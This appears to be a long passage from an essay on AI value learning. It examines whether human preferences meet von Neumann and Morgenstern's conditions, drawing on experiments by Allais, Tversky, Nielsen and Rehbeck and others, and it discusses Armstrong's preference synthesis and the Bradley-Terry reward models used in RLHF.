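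Greaves recounts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi and Sen never really engaged with each other on this point. Harsanyi accused Sen of an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which one adds up people's utilities but refuses to call them welfare. Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a character much like Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers mean if they don't come from gambles, and the other character answers that they "reflect my introspection on the subject".

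Hibbard's model humans supply numbers of Sen's kind, something like introspective judgments of well-being, and Hibbard uses them to choose between gambles. Harsanyi began with utilities derived from gambles and wanted to interpret them as well-being. Both approaches require the well-being scale to agree with the scale derived from gambles.

If they disagree, the agent can violate the unanimous wishes of the people it serves. Suppose everyone on the designers' list, like the woman, rates the three futures at 1, 0.5 and 0 but refuses any operation with less than a 90 percent chance of success. An agent that uses the plain average would go ahead with an operation that had a 70 percent chance of success, although every one of them would refuse it.

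Hibbard's function $f$, which gives extra weight to low ratings, can cause the opposite conflict. With $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$, a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.625, while 0 and 1 stay the same, so the agent operates only if the chance of success is above 62.5 percent. Suppose that people's ratings do match the gambles they would accept, so they all want an operation with a 60 percent chance of success. The agent would refuse to operate, because $f$ also determines how cautious it is. Some philosophers would accept this conflict, because a gamble that everybody likes can leave people very unequal, as it would here, with four in ten confined to bed.

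### Should caution follow strength of preference?

The best defense of Hibbard is that a rational person's attitude to risk should follow strength of preference. If a limp really is halfway between being confined to bed and recovery, the woman stands to gain as much from the operation as to lose, so she should want it whenever success is more likely than failure. On this view, insisting on a 90 percent chance of success is too cautious, and an agent that averages her ratings would serve her better than her own decision.

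This reply has some force, particularly if she is just frightened of surgery. But she may have a good reason to be careful, because she will have the operation only once, and a good average over many patients won't help her if hers fails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions don't show that she is wrong, since someone with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 meets them all. The reply therefore depends on a further principle of rationality, and an agent built on that principle would override people's attitudes to risk in decisions about their own lives.

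Greaves connects the scales differently. She argues that before decision theory, people had a reasonably clear idea of which lives are better than others, but no exact idea of how much better. She compares this to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. On her account, Harsanyi made the vague idea of "how much better" precise by tying it to gambles, so there was no separate scale of well-being for him to get wrong.

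Greaves knows of only three attempts to define such a scale without gambles. One counts the steps of happiness between two states, and another looks for a physical quantity in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. Both assume that only happiness matters, and neither guarantees that equal distances on the scale are equally important. The third adds up separate contributions from things like health, housing and food, which works only if the value of each doesn't depend on the others. She tentatively concludes that these difficulties favour the scale from gambles.

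Her argument supports Harsanyi more than Hibbard. If she is right, the woman's rating of 0.5 has no exact meaning of its own, and the precise number is the 0.9 from her gambles. The agent should then stop asking for ratings. Instead, it could show a model human three futures and ask how likely the best would have to be for a gamble between the best and the worst to be as good as the middle one.

This would be an improvement if people meet the four conditions. If they don't, different questions will give different utilities for the same future. The method would also depend on model humans taking the same risks as real people, and the language models that Liu and colleagues tested were poor at predicting people's choices about risk.

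### Futures that include the agent's own actions

Hibbard separately argues that violations of independence "do not prevent an agent from deciding". The independence condition compares lotteries that have some future in common. Hibbard's futures are records of actions as well as observations, so futures that follow different actions always differ, if only in those actions. Two different actions therefore never lead to lotteries with a shared future. He says that violations of continuity do not prevent an agent from deciding either, because it looks for the best action and does not need probabilities that would make it indifferent.

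The fine-grained definition of futures has the advantage of allowing for the doctor's preference for a coin toss. If the record includes the toss, then "Ann got the dose after a fair toss" and "the doctor simply gave Ann the dose" are different futures, and the first can have a higher utility. His preference then breaks no condition. It seemed to break one only because the description left out the toss, which he cared about.

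But the same move makes independence almost impossible to violate, so designers can't use it to distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every future in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to the rest. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations of behaviour works the same way.

An agent that decides without difficulty can still do harm. Imagine an AI system at a clinic that must plan for a complication with a 10 percent chance of occurring. The safe treatment always leaves the patient with a limp, while the risky one leads to full recovery 95 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the patient bedridden. In advance, the risky treatment adds only a 0.5 percent chance of the worst result, which the system treats as negligible, so it plans for that treatment and buys the equipment. If the complication then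 occurs, the chance of the worst result rises to 5 percent, which the system won't accept, so it switches to the safe treatment and the equipment goes to waste. If it had foreseen the switch, it might have locked away the drugs for the safe treatment to stop itself from switching.

Only the probability of needing the treatments has changed. Hibbard concedes that agents which violate continuity or independence may change their decisions "in unintuitive ways" as probabilities change, and this is an example. His definition doesn't remove the problem. If the system commits itself to a treatment at the start, the futures without the complication differ only in the record of that commitment, which doesn't affect the patient. If it puts off the decision, two plans can begin with the same action and share every future in which the complication never occurs, so they have futures in common even by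 Hibbard's definition.

Hibbard's agent would not behave like this, since it maximises expected utility, but the people it learns from might. The fine-grained futures help them only if their ratings can reflect the details. The display in equation 10 may show that Ann is well and Bob is ill without showing whether the doctor tossed a coin. Histories with and without the toss would then get the same rating, and the agent would have no reason to toss a coin.

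## Whether human preferences meet these conditions

Researchers have tested people against conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's for more than sixty years, and people break them regularly. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, concludes from this that people have no consistent utility functions. He is probably right, but the experimental evidence is uneven. How often people break a condition depends a lot on how the experimenter asks, and many people change their answers once they see the conflict. Ordinary experiments hardly test completeness, and the best argument against it is philosophical.

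### Completeness and small improvements

Suppose a woman can become a lawyer or a musician, and after long thought she doesn't find either career better. If they were equally good for her, a law career that paid $500 a year more would be better than music. But she may well still find neither better. If so, the two original careers weren't equally good for her, and her preferences violate completeness, which requires that one option be better or that the two be equally good.

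Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The obvious reply is that she doesn't know enough. She may not know how each career would turn out, or she may be unsure what she cares about, like a donor who can't decide whether children's lives matter more than the oceans. According to this reply, if she had full knowledge, she would see that one career was better or that they were exactly equal.

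In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) describes an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang imagines someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about how good they taste to her. Neither tastes better, and adding whipped cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it taste better than the sorbet. Because the taster has the final say about her own taste and has nothing left to find out, Chang concludes that ignorance can't explain why she finds the two hard to compare.

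This argument is fairly persuasive for desserts, though it assumes that people know their own preferences well, and the men who defended photographs they had rejected did not. It is less persuasive for careers, and much less so for whole futures, where there is always more to find out. Most hard choices probably involve both ignorance and incomparability, and hesitation may feel the same whichever causes it.

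The philosopher John Broome has defended another reply, that "better" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and there may be no exact salary at which law overtakes music. On this account, law is better under some acceptable ways of making "better" precise and worse under others.

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it establishes. Joseph Raz held that no relation of value holds between such options, so either choice is rational and the person simply chooses. Chang thinks the options can be compared, but that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her reasons is that people facing a hard choice sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if the options couldn't be compared. In her view, a person can create such a reason by committing to an option.

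A utility function can't accommodate either account, because one number is always above, below or equal to another. Suppose a model human rates both careers at 0.70 and the better-paid law career at 0.71. Hibbard's agent would then have a reason to steer the woman into law for $500 a year. If she merely didn't know which career was better, the ratings at least estimate the answer, but if the careers are incomparable, the ratings are falsely precise. If Chang is right about commitment, no rating could give the answer in advance, because the woman has to commit herself first. Goodman infers that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. That seems too strong, since a machine could still leave such choices to people. But it would have to recognise them, and a table of ratings doesn't mark them.

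Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because most experiments make people choose. Someone who can't compare two gambles picks one anyway and appears to prefer it. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people leave gambles unranked even though their rankings affected their pay. A large minority did so, though not often, and people were less consistent when they had to choose. These were small gambles for money, which are about the easiest things to compare, so incomplete preferences are presumably more common for things like careers.

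They are also likely among futures that nobody has had a reason to compare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of consulting ones they already have. Sotala gives the example of American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, somebody had to decide whether a farmer could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Farmers asked about this a century earlier would have made up their answers on the spot.

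### Transitivity and changes of mind

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce circular preferences. Each gamble in a series had a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before and a slightly smaller prize. The chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart, so some people chose between them by the size of the prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so these people chose between those two by the chance of winning. They therefore preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

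Tversky had selected these participants in a preliminary session because they seemed inclined to choose this way, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how common the pattern is. People also sometimes answer the same question differently, so it is hard to say what counts as a circle. Tversky asked about each pair repeatedly and looked at which gamble a person chose more often.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected to this in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). Suppose a man is in one of three moods, each a third of the time. In the first he ranks three gambles A, B, C from best to worst, in the second B, C, A, and in the third C, A, B. His preferences are transitive at every moment. But he chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, so his majority choices form a cycle.

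A stricter test uses the fact that a single ranking can contain at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If someone always chooses by some ranking, even one that keeps changing, the frequencies of these choices must satisfy

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \leq 2$$

The man with three moods scores exactly 2, while someone with a fixed circular preference would score 3. Regenwetter and colleagues found that most apparently circular choices were compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

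Hibbard's design can handle moods to some extent, because Equation 11 averages a person's ratings over the states they may be in. If in each mood the man rates his favourite gamble at 1, the middle one at 0.5 and the last at 0, each gamble averages 0.5 over his three moods and the agent treats them as equal, which seems reasonable. But the ratings have to come from a fair sample of moods. If they all come from one afternoon, the agent will act on a passing preference.

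There is also a kind of circle that doesn't depend on moods or on small differences being hard to see. Suppose each of three gambles pays according to the same roll of a die:

| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €10 | €20 |
| Gamble B | €10 | €20 | €0 |
| Gamble C | €20 | €0 | €10 |

Suppose a draw has three equally likely results, which pay €0, €10 and €20 under lottery A, €10, €20 and €0 under B, and €20, €0 and €10 under C. Someone who chooses A over B will usually end up €10 worse off than with B, but she can't regret missing out on €20. If that large regret matters more to her than two small ones, she prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, she prefers B to C and C to A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats all three as the same lottery, because each gives equal chances of €0, €10 and €20, so she should have no preference among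 them.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) used gambles chosen because earlier studies had found that they produced circular choices. Of the 237 participants, a substantial minority (28 percent) made circular choices at least once in two opportunities. Even so, transitivity looks like the condition that people come closest to meeting.

### Independence and the Allais paradox

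The French economist Maurice Allais described the most famous violation of independence in 1953. In its ticket version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets and win an amount in millions of francs:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First question, risky option | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second question, safe option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
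| Second question, risky option | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first question, because it makes them rich for certain, and the risky option in the second, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utility function can represent this pair of choices. The first choice implies

$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

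and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves $0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$. The second choice implies exactly the reverse. The table makes the reason visible. Within each question, the last column is the same for both options, so by independence it shouldn't matter, and without it the two questions are identical.

Allais thought these choices were reasonable. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) emphasises that Allais offered them as an argument about "the rational man", not as a prediction of how people behave. His opponent, Leonard Savage, had built a theory of rational choice on a version of independence, but made the choices it forbids when Allais first put the questions to him. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden) examines how Savage then persuaded himself that he had made an error.

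It is unclear how common the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top prize, and the experimenter presents each lottery as a simple list of probabilities, but other designs can reverse it.

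Model humans would be judging futures whose stakes are enormous but, for them, hypothetical, and Allais's pattern is especially likely to appear in those circumstances. So although a fragile effect is generally less of an obstacle for Hibbard, its fragility may not help him much here.

In the related common-ratio effect, many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $40, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in both. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and again found that the result depended systematically on experimental design.

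Some of the effect may come from random errors. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility and slightly prefers the safe $30, but sometimes chooses the other option by mistake, more often when the two are close in utility. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Under the logit model, a standard model of such errors, if she takes the safe option 80 percent of the time in the first pair, she will take the $30 gamble only about 59 percent of the time in the second. A group of people like her would seem to become more willing to take risks when the chances of winning are low, even though their preferences had not changed.

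To get round this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. Their paper, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, reports that people showed no systematic common-ratio preference. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that the valuation test is itself biased and can't predict much even about people who maximise expected utility.

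In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues compare the common-ratio pattern with Allais's over a wide range of payoffs and probabilities. They report regularities that conflict with both expected utility and its leading alternatives. So it is fairly safe to conclude that expected utility doesn't describe people's choices exactly, but it is much less clear what does.

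People also make choices that are harder to defend than Allais's. In one question that Herweg and colleagues used, two gambles each offer a 20 percent chance of €30. The first also offers a 42 percent chance of €9, compared with 38 percent for the second, and both otherwise pay nothing. Anyone who prefers €9 to nothing and meets the independence condition must choose the first. In an earlier experiment with smaller payoffs, 42 percent of 90 people chose the second.

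They may have had a reason. Both gambles depended on the same random draw, and in one fifth of cases the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. A person who dreads that comparison might knowingly give up the extra chance of €9. As with the doctor's coin toss, describing the futures in more detail would remove the violation, because "nothing, when I could have had €30" would be a different future from plain "nothing", with a lower utility. But the model human would then have to see the rejected gamble, which a display of what actually happened doesn't include.

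### Continuity and values that people refuse to trade

Hardly any experiments test continuity directly. To violate it, someone must refuse a trade at every probability, however small, and an experimenter can test only a few probabilities. The evidence comes mostly from what people say about values they would not trade for anything.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have studied values that people refuse to trade off against others, which they call sacred values. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a large sum on saving a child's life or on other hospital needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs, but they also thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose between two children, they respected him more for taking his time. In the first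 case, they objected to his willingness to weigh a child's life against money.

People who say they would not trade a life for any amount of money are, if taken at face value, valuing a life infinitely more than money. A utility function that uses ordinary numbers can't represent this. If the life has a utility of 1 and the money a utility of 0.001, an agent maximizing expected utility will accept up to about one chance in a thousand of losing the life to get the money. Giving the money a smaller positive utility lowers the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero.

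The best reply is that people routinely accept such trades when nobody describes them that way. Anyone who drives across town to save a few dollars on a television accepts a tiny extra risk of killing somebody. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who called a value absolute often agreed to compromise it when the harm was small or unlikely enough, or when they had tried to think of exceptions. Tetlock also found that people tolerate a forbidden trade more readily when somebody redescribes it, for example by pointing out that the hospital's money could save other lives.

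This suggests that most people meet the continuity condition in their behaviour but reject it in principle. Rejecting it may still express something they value, such as being the kind of person who doesn't weigh a child's life against lesser goods. Most of them would condemn an agent that inferred such a trade-off from their driving and then acted on it openly. It also matters whether a model human follows the principle or the behaviour when it rates a future. It may apply the principle when shown one child's death, but not when shown a country with slightly more traffic accidents.

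### Whether the answer depends on the question

The four conditions assume that a person has one preference between any two lotteries, however the lotteries are described. Hibbard's ratings depend on this assumption more directly than on anything else in the theorem, because a rating is an answer to a question, and someone has to choose how to ask it.

People's choices sometimes vary even when the question stays the same. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, to choose between some pairs of gambles more than once. Among those who had said that their choices should stay the same, 46 percent changed at least one. Herweg and colleagues found that 40 percent of participants did not treat two gambles alike when both offered the same chances of the same sums but matched those sums to different numbers in the draw.

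A bigger problem is that different ways of asking can produce opposite preferences. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared gambles that offer a high chance of a modest prize, such as a 90 percent chance of $10, with gambles that offer a low chance of a larger prize, such as a 20 percent chance of $50. Many people would rather play the first type but put a higher price on the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had caused this. They repeated the test with real money and tighter controls, and the reversals persisted.

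Someone's prices can imply that they want the second gamble even though they choose the first. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman suggests that circular preferences explain only a small part of this effect. The main cause seems to be that people overprice the gamble with the large prize, perhaps because a price and a prize are both amounts of money. Asking for a rating between 0 and 1 is a third method. It may not agree with either of the others, and an agent can use only one of the three.

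Ratings may also fail to reflect how large something is. In one survey, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds polluted with oil. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average offers were about the same. One explanation is that people imagine a single oil-soaked bird and base their offer on how that image makes them feel. Another is that they see their offer as a donation to a good cause, which needn't rise with the number of birds.

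Economists argued for years about how far such results discredit surveys of this kind. Defenders pointed out that people often do offer more money for larger benefits in better-designed surveys, and that participants may not have noticed the difference in size because each read only one number. But a model human that rates one future at a time has the same limitation. Suppose one oil spill is a hundred times larger than another, but each lowers the ratings by 0.05. The agent has one clean-up crew, which has a 60 percent chance of stopping the large spill or a 70 percent chance of stopping the small one. The expected gain is 0.030 for the large spill and 0.035 for the small one, so the agent sends the crew to the small spill.

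Showing model humans both futures side by side would help here. But the designers would then have to choose which comparisons to show, and that choice also affects people's answers, as in the attraction effect.

The prices people say they would pay can also depend on an irrelevant number. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for items such as a bottle of wine or a computer keyboard. The students then named the most they would pay, and those with higher digits named much higher prices. Almost all of them still offered more for the better of two wines, so they seemed to know which items were better but not how much they were worth. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness".

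Replications have found smaller effects than the original study. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects for everyday goods and none for gambles, while other replications have found effects in between. This is reassuring for goods with familiar prices, which people can fall back on, but nobody has a familiar rating for a future in which people live to be 300. If someone more or less arbitrarily rates the first future in a session 0.8, they may well rate later ones relative to it.

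Coherent arbitrariness would do the most damage to equation 12, which needs the distances between ratings to mean something and not just their order.

Designers could reduce these effects by asking each model human the same question in several ways, in random order, and averaging the answers. This would cancel out influences that raise some answers and lower others, such as the order of the questions. It wouldn't correct for insensitivity to scale, which affects every version in the same way. Someone would also still have to decide which versions to include and how much weight to give each.

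### Errors or values

How designers should handle these violations depends on whether people consider them mistakes. If someone is embarrassed to see that his choices are circular, a utility function that removes the circularity may serve him better than his own choices do, but it misrepresents him if he stands by those choices.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people accept six rules of choice, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C". Participants first saw the rules in abstract form, with coloured circles standing for gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make choices for them, for real money, or to choose for themselves. About 85 percent accepted each rule. Only about 10 percent accepted rules that prescribed the opposite, so participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown.

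The participants then chose between gambles that earlier studies had used to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't make them any more likely to follow it. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
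| Same choice when asked again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Higher chances of larger prizes are better | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| **All 468 conflicts** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |

When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they corrected the choices more than three times as often as they gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes, but they do not claim that all of them are. They attribute many of the unresolved conflicts to fatigue, since people left more conflicts unresolved towards the end of the session.

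The result for independence is much weaker than the total suggests. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this rule again online with 500 people. Those who had accepted it changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts and dropped it in 24 percent. But people who had accepted the *opposite* rule changed their choices to fit that rule in 31 percent of conflicts and dropped it in 22 percent. This looks more like a general tendency to go along with a rule than respect for independence. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence, while high scorers did each about equally often. This counts against the idea that reflection leads people to accept independence.

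*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, giving equal weight to each person who broke a rule, however often they broke it. It found that people corrected their choices significantly more often for the sensible rule than for its opposite only for transitivity and the rule about removing an unchosen option. For the rule about repeated questions, so few people had accepted the opposite that the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference.

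Bayle and colleagues ran an online experiment with 451 people on removing an unchosen option. People who had accepted the sensible rule corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The effect is real but far smaller than in the laboratory. Of these participants, 51 percent had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many didn't understand what the coloured circles meant.

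Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design favoured the rules, because any sensible rule looks attractive next to absurd alternatives and nothing in the material gave people a reason to reject one. They therefore left out the absurd rules and, for about half of the participants, displayed the gambles in a way that made it easy to compare what each would pay in the same draw. They also let everyone revise all their answers, including people who had never accepted a rule. In this version, acceptance ranged from 83 percent for the rule about higher chances to 40 percent for the rule about replacing a shared part, which Allais's choices break.

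About a quarter of the behaviour the experimenters recorded was a violation they could classify clearly. In 70 percent of these cases, the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it, while in the other 30 percent the person corrected their choices and accepted it. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, probably because the experimenters had chosen gambles where regret gives people a reason to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The layout of the gambles made no systematic difference.

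In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed 29 people the argument for or against independence, whichever conflicted with their own answers to Allais's questions. Violations of independence persisted. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Bayle and colleagues note that two much larger recent studies confirmed the result. Herweg and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Daniel Benjamin and others in which people saw the same decision presented both as one gamble and as a series of steps. On average, they revised their answers toward what independence requires.

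These results conflict less than they appear to. Many people side with an abstract rule when they see only the rule and their own inconsistency, but more of them keep the inconsistency when they also see a reason for it, such as regret or certainty. Most people seem to regard circular choices as mistakes unless they have a special reason for them. A large share of people reject independence even after thinking about it, and experiments can't settle whether they are right to. Nobody has run a comparable test on completeness. However, one participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, who had switched all their inconsistent choices to what the rule would pick, remarked that these were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". That participant may have had no preference in those cases until the rule supplied one.

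Hibbard's designers could similarly show each model human its conflicting ratings and let it revise them. This would probably remove many plain errors, including some insensitivity to scale, because few people would insist that 200,000 birds matter no more than 2,000. But it would also let the designers influence the result in a new way, because the revisions would depend on which conflicts they pointed out and which arguments they supplied. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, real people who had this opportunity and were paid according to their answers still left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved.

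## Ways to represent preferences that fail the conditions

Designers who accept that people's preferences fail von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions have three main options. They can fit one utility function to the conflicting judgments, use several utility functions at once, or represent something other than preferences.

### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, published a research agenda for building a utility function for each person. He does not think human preferences are close to being a utility function, but he wants to build one because utility functions seem to stay the same when an AI system modifies itself, while other kinds of goals may drift.

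The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions. Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences can be found in the small mental models people use to compare situations that differ in a single respect. He calls these comparisons partial preferences. Examples are "I wish I were rich" and "this is much worse if there are witnesses." They are features of how a person thinks, not how the person acts, so his own impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. He admits that counting them as the person's preferences is a choice.

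The AI finds partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that leave people in a normal state of mind, because longer questioning can create new preferences. This is almost the reverse of Hibbard's method, which immerses a model human in an unfamiliar future. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.

The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each to cover all possible worlds, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. Above these are preferences about the synthesis itself. For example, a philosopher might want a simpler result than most people would. The process also removes false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy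 and respected, the synthesis keeps his wish for happiness and respect and steers him away from that person.

Suppose a woman's career is a reason to live in the city, with a weight of 3, and her love of quiet is a reason to live in a village, with a weight of 2. The synthesis ranks the city higher. If she also wishes she cared less about her career, and this wish halves the career weight to 1.5, the synthesis ranks the village higher. The synthesis takes account of her conflicting reasons and her opinion of them, which a single rating of each home would leave out. But its output is still one number per future. If she can't compare the two lives, the synthesis ranks them anyway, and the ranking depends on how much her wish to care less should count.

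Armstrong acknowledges that the designers construct the result, and he hopes that different ways of constructing it will all avoid disaster. His *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through it made him suspect that partial preferences can be combined more cleanly than in his agenda.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, objects that too many parts of the design have to be worked out by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, then did much better with large models that had almost none. The critique also suggests that most of the difficulty is probably in the first step, finding the model inside someone's head, because an AI would have to understand people roughly as people do. An AI trained only to predict people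 would tend toward a more detailed description, closer to biology, in which values don't appear. The preferences about preferences are another weak point, because people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if followed.

In the discussion under the critique, a reader replied that all of machine learning has to solve the problem of extending judgments to new cases. The AI could look for cases on which its candidate interpretations disagree and ask people about them. This would probably help with ordinary disagreements. But the cases that separate the interpretations may be very strange, and people's answers are least reliable in such cases. Armstrong also wants to give those answers less weight.

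Some partial preferences also can't be extended to all possible worlds without solving a philosophical problem. For example, someone who values happy experiences has to know which physical systems have experiences before using that preference to rank every world. Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of the time could not do this.

### One score from many comparisons

Developers of chatbots already fit a single number to conflicting judgments, though for answers to a prompt instead of futures. People see two answers and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score by predicting human judgments. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

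$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same number to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged.

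The distances between these scores reflect how consistently people choose, which need not match how much they care. Almost everyone would choose $11 over $10, so the fitted difference would be very large, although the gain is only a dollar. If people were evenly split between living in a democracy and living in a rich dictatorship, the fitted difference would be zero, although most of them may care a great deal about the choice. An agent that ranked lotteries by their average score would be using the wrong distances, even if everyone met all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

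The formula also leaves no room for circles. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The odds are 2 to 1 in every comparison, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. To reproduce the choices exactly, A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. But differences around a loop always cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

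The required differences add up to 2.08, so no such scores exist. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle.

Developers usually fit the formula whether or not the rule holds. The best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In the circle above, every option wins one comparison and loses one on average, so the three scores are equal and the model predicts 50 percent for every comparison. People choosing at random would produce the same scores. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The poor fit is also easy to miss, because the average error that training minimises is 0.69, only slightly above the lowest possible 0.64.

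When a circle is uneven, the fitted scores can reverse what most people think. Suppose people's choices are those in the middle column:

| Comparison | People's choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% |
| A over C | 40% | 70% |

The fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. They put A well above C, although 60 percent of people prefer C to A.

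### Cycles in human feedback

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for training on human preferences, attributes cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons, as with Tversky's gambles. A group can produce cycles even when every member is consistent, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows using Condorcet's paradox. If three labellers (the people who compare the answers) each hold a different one of the rankings of the man with three moods in the previous section, every majority is two to one, which gives the even circle above. No reward model can represent these majorities, whatever formula links its scores to people's choices.

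Pairwise comparisons can hide disagreement even without a cycle. The survey reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that when annotators have different preferences, researchers can't tell from pairwise choices alone which preferences exist and how common they are. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person compares only one pair, every comparison splits evenly in both populations, even though nobody in the first ranks B at the top and a third of the second does. To detect this difference, researchers have to ask people to rank at least three answers.

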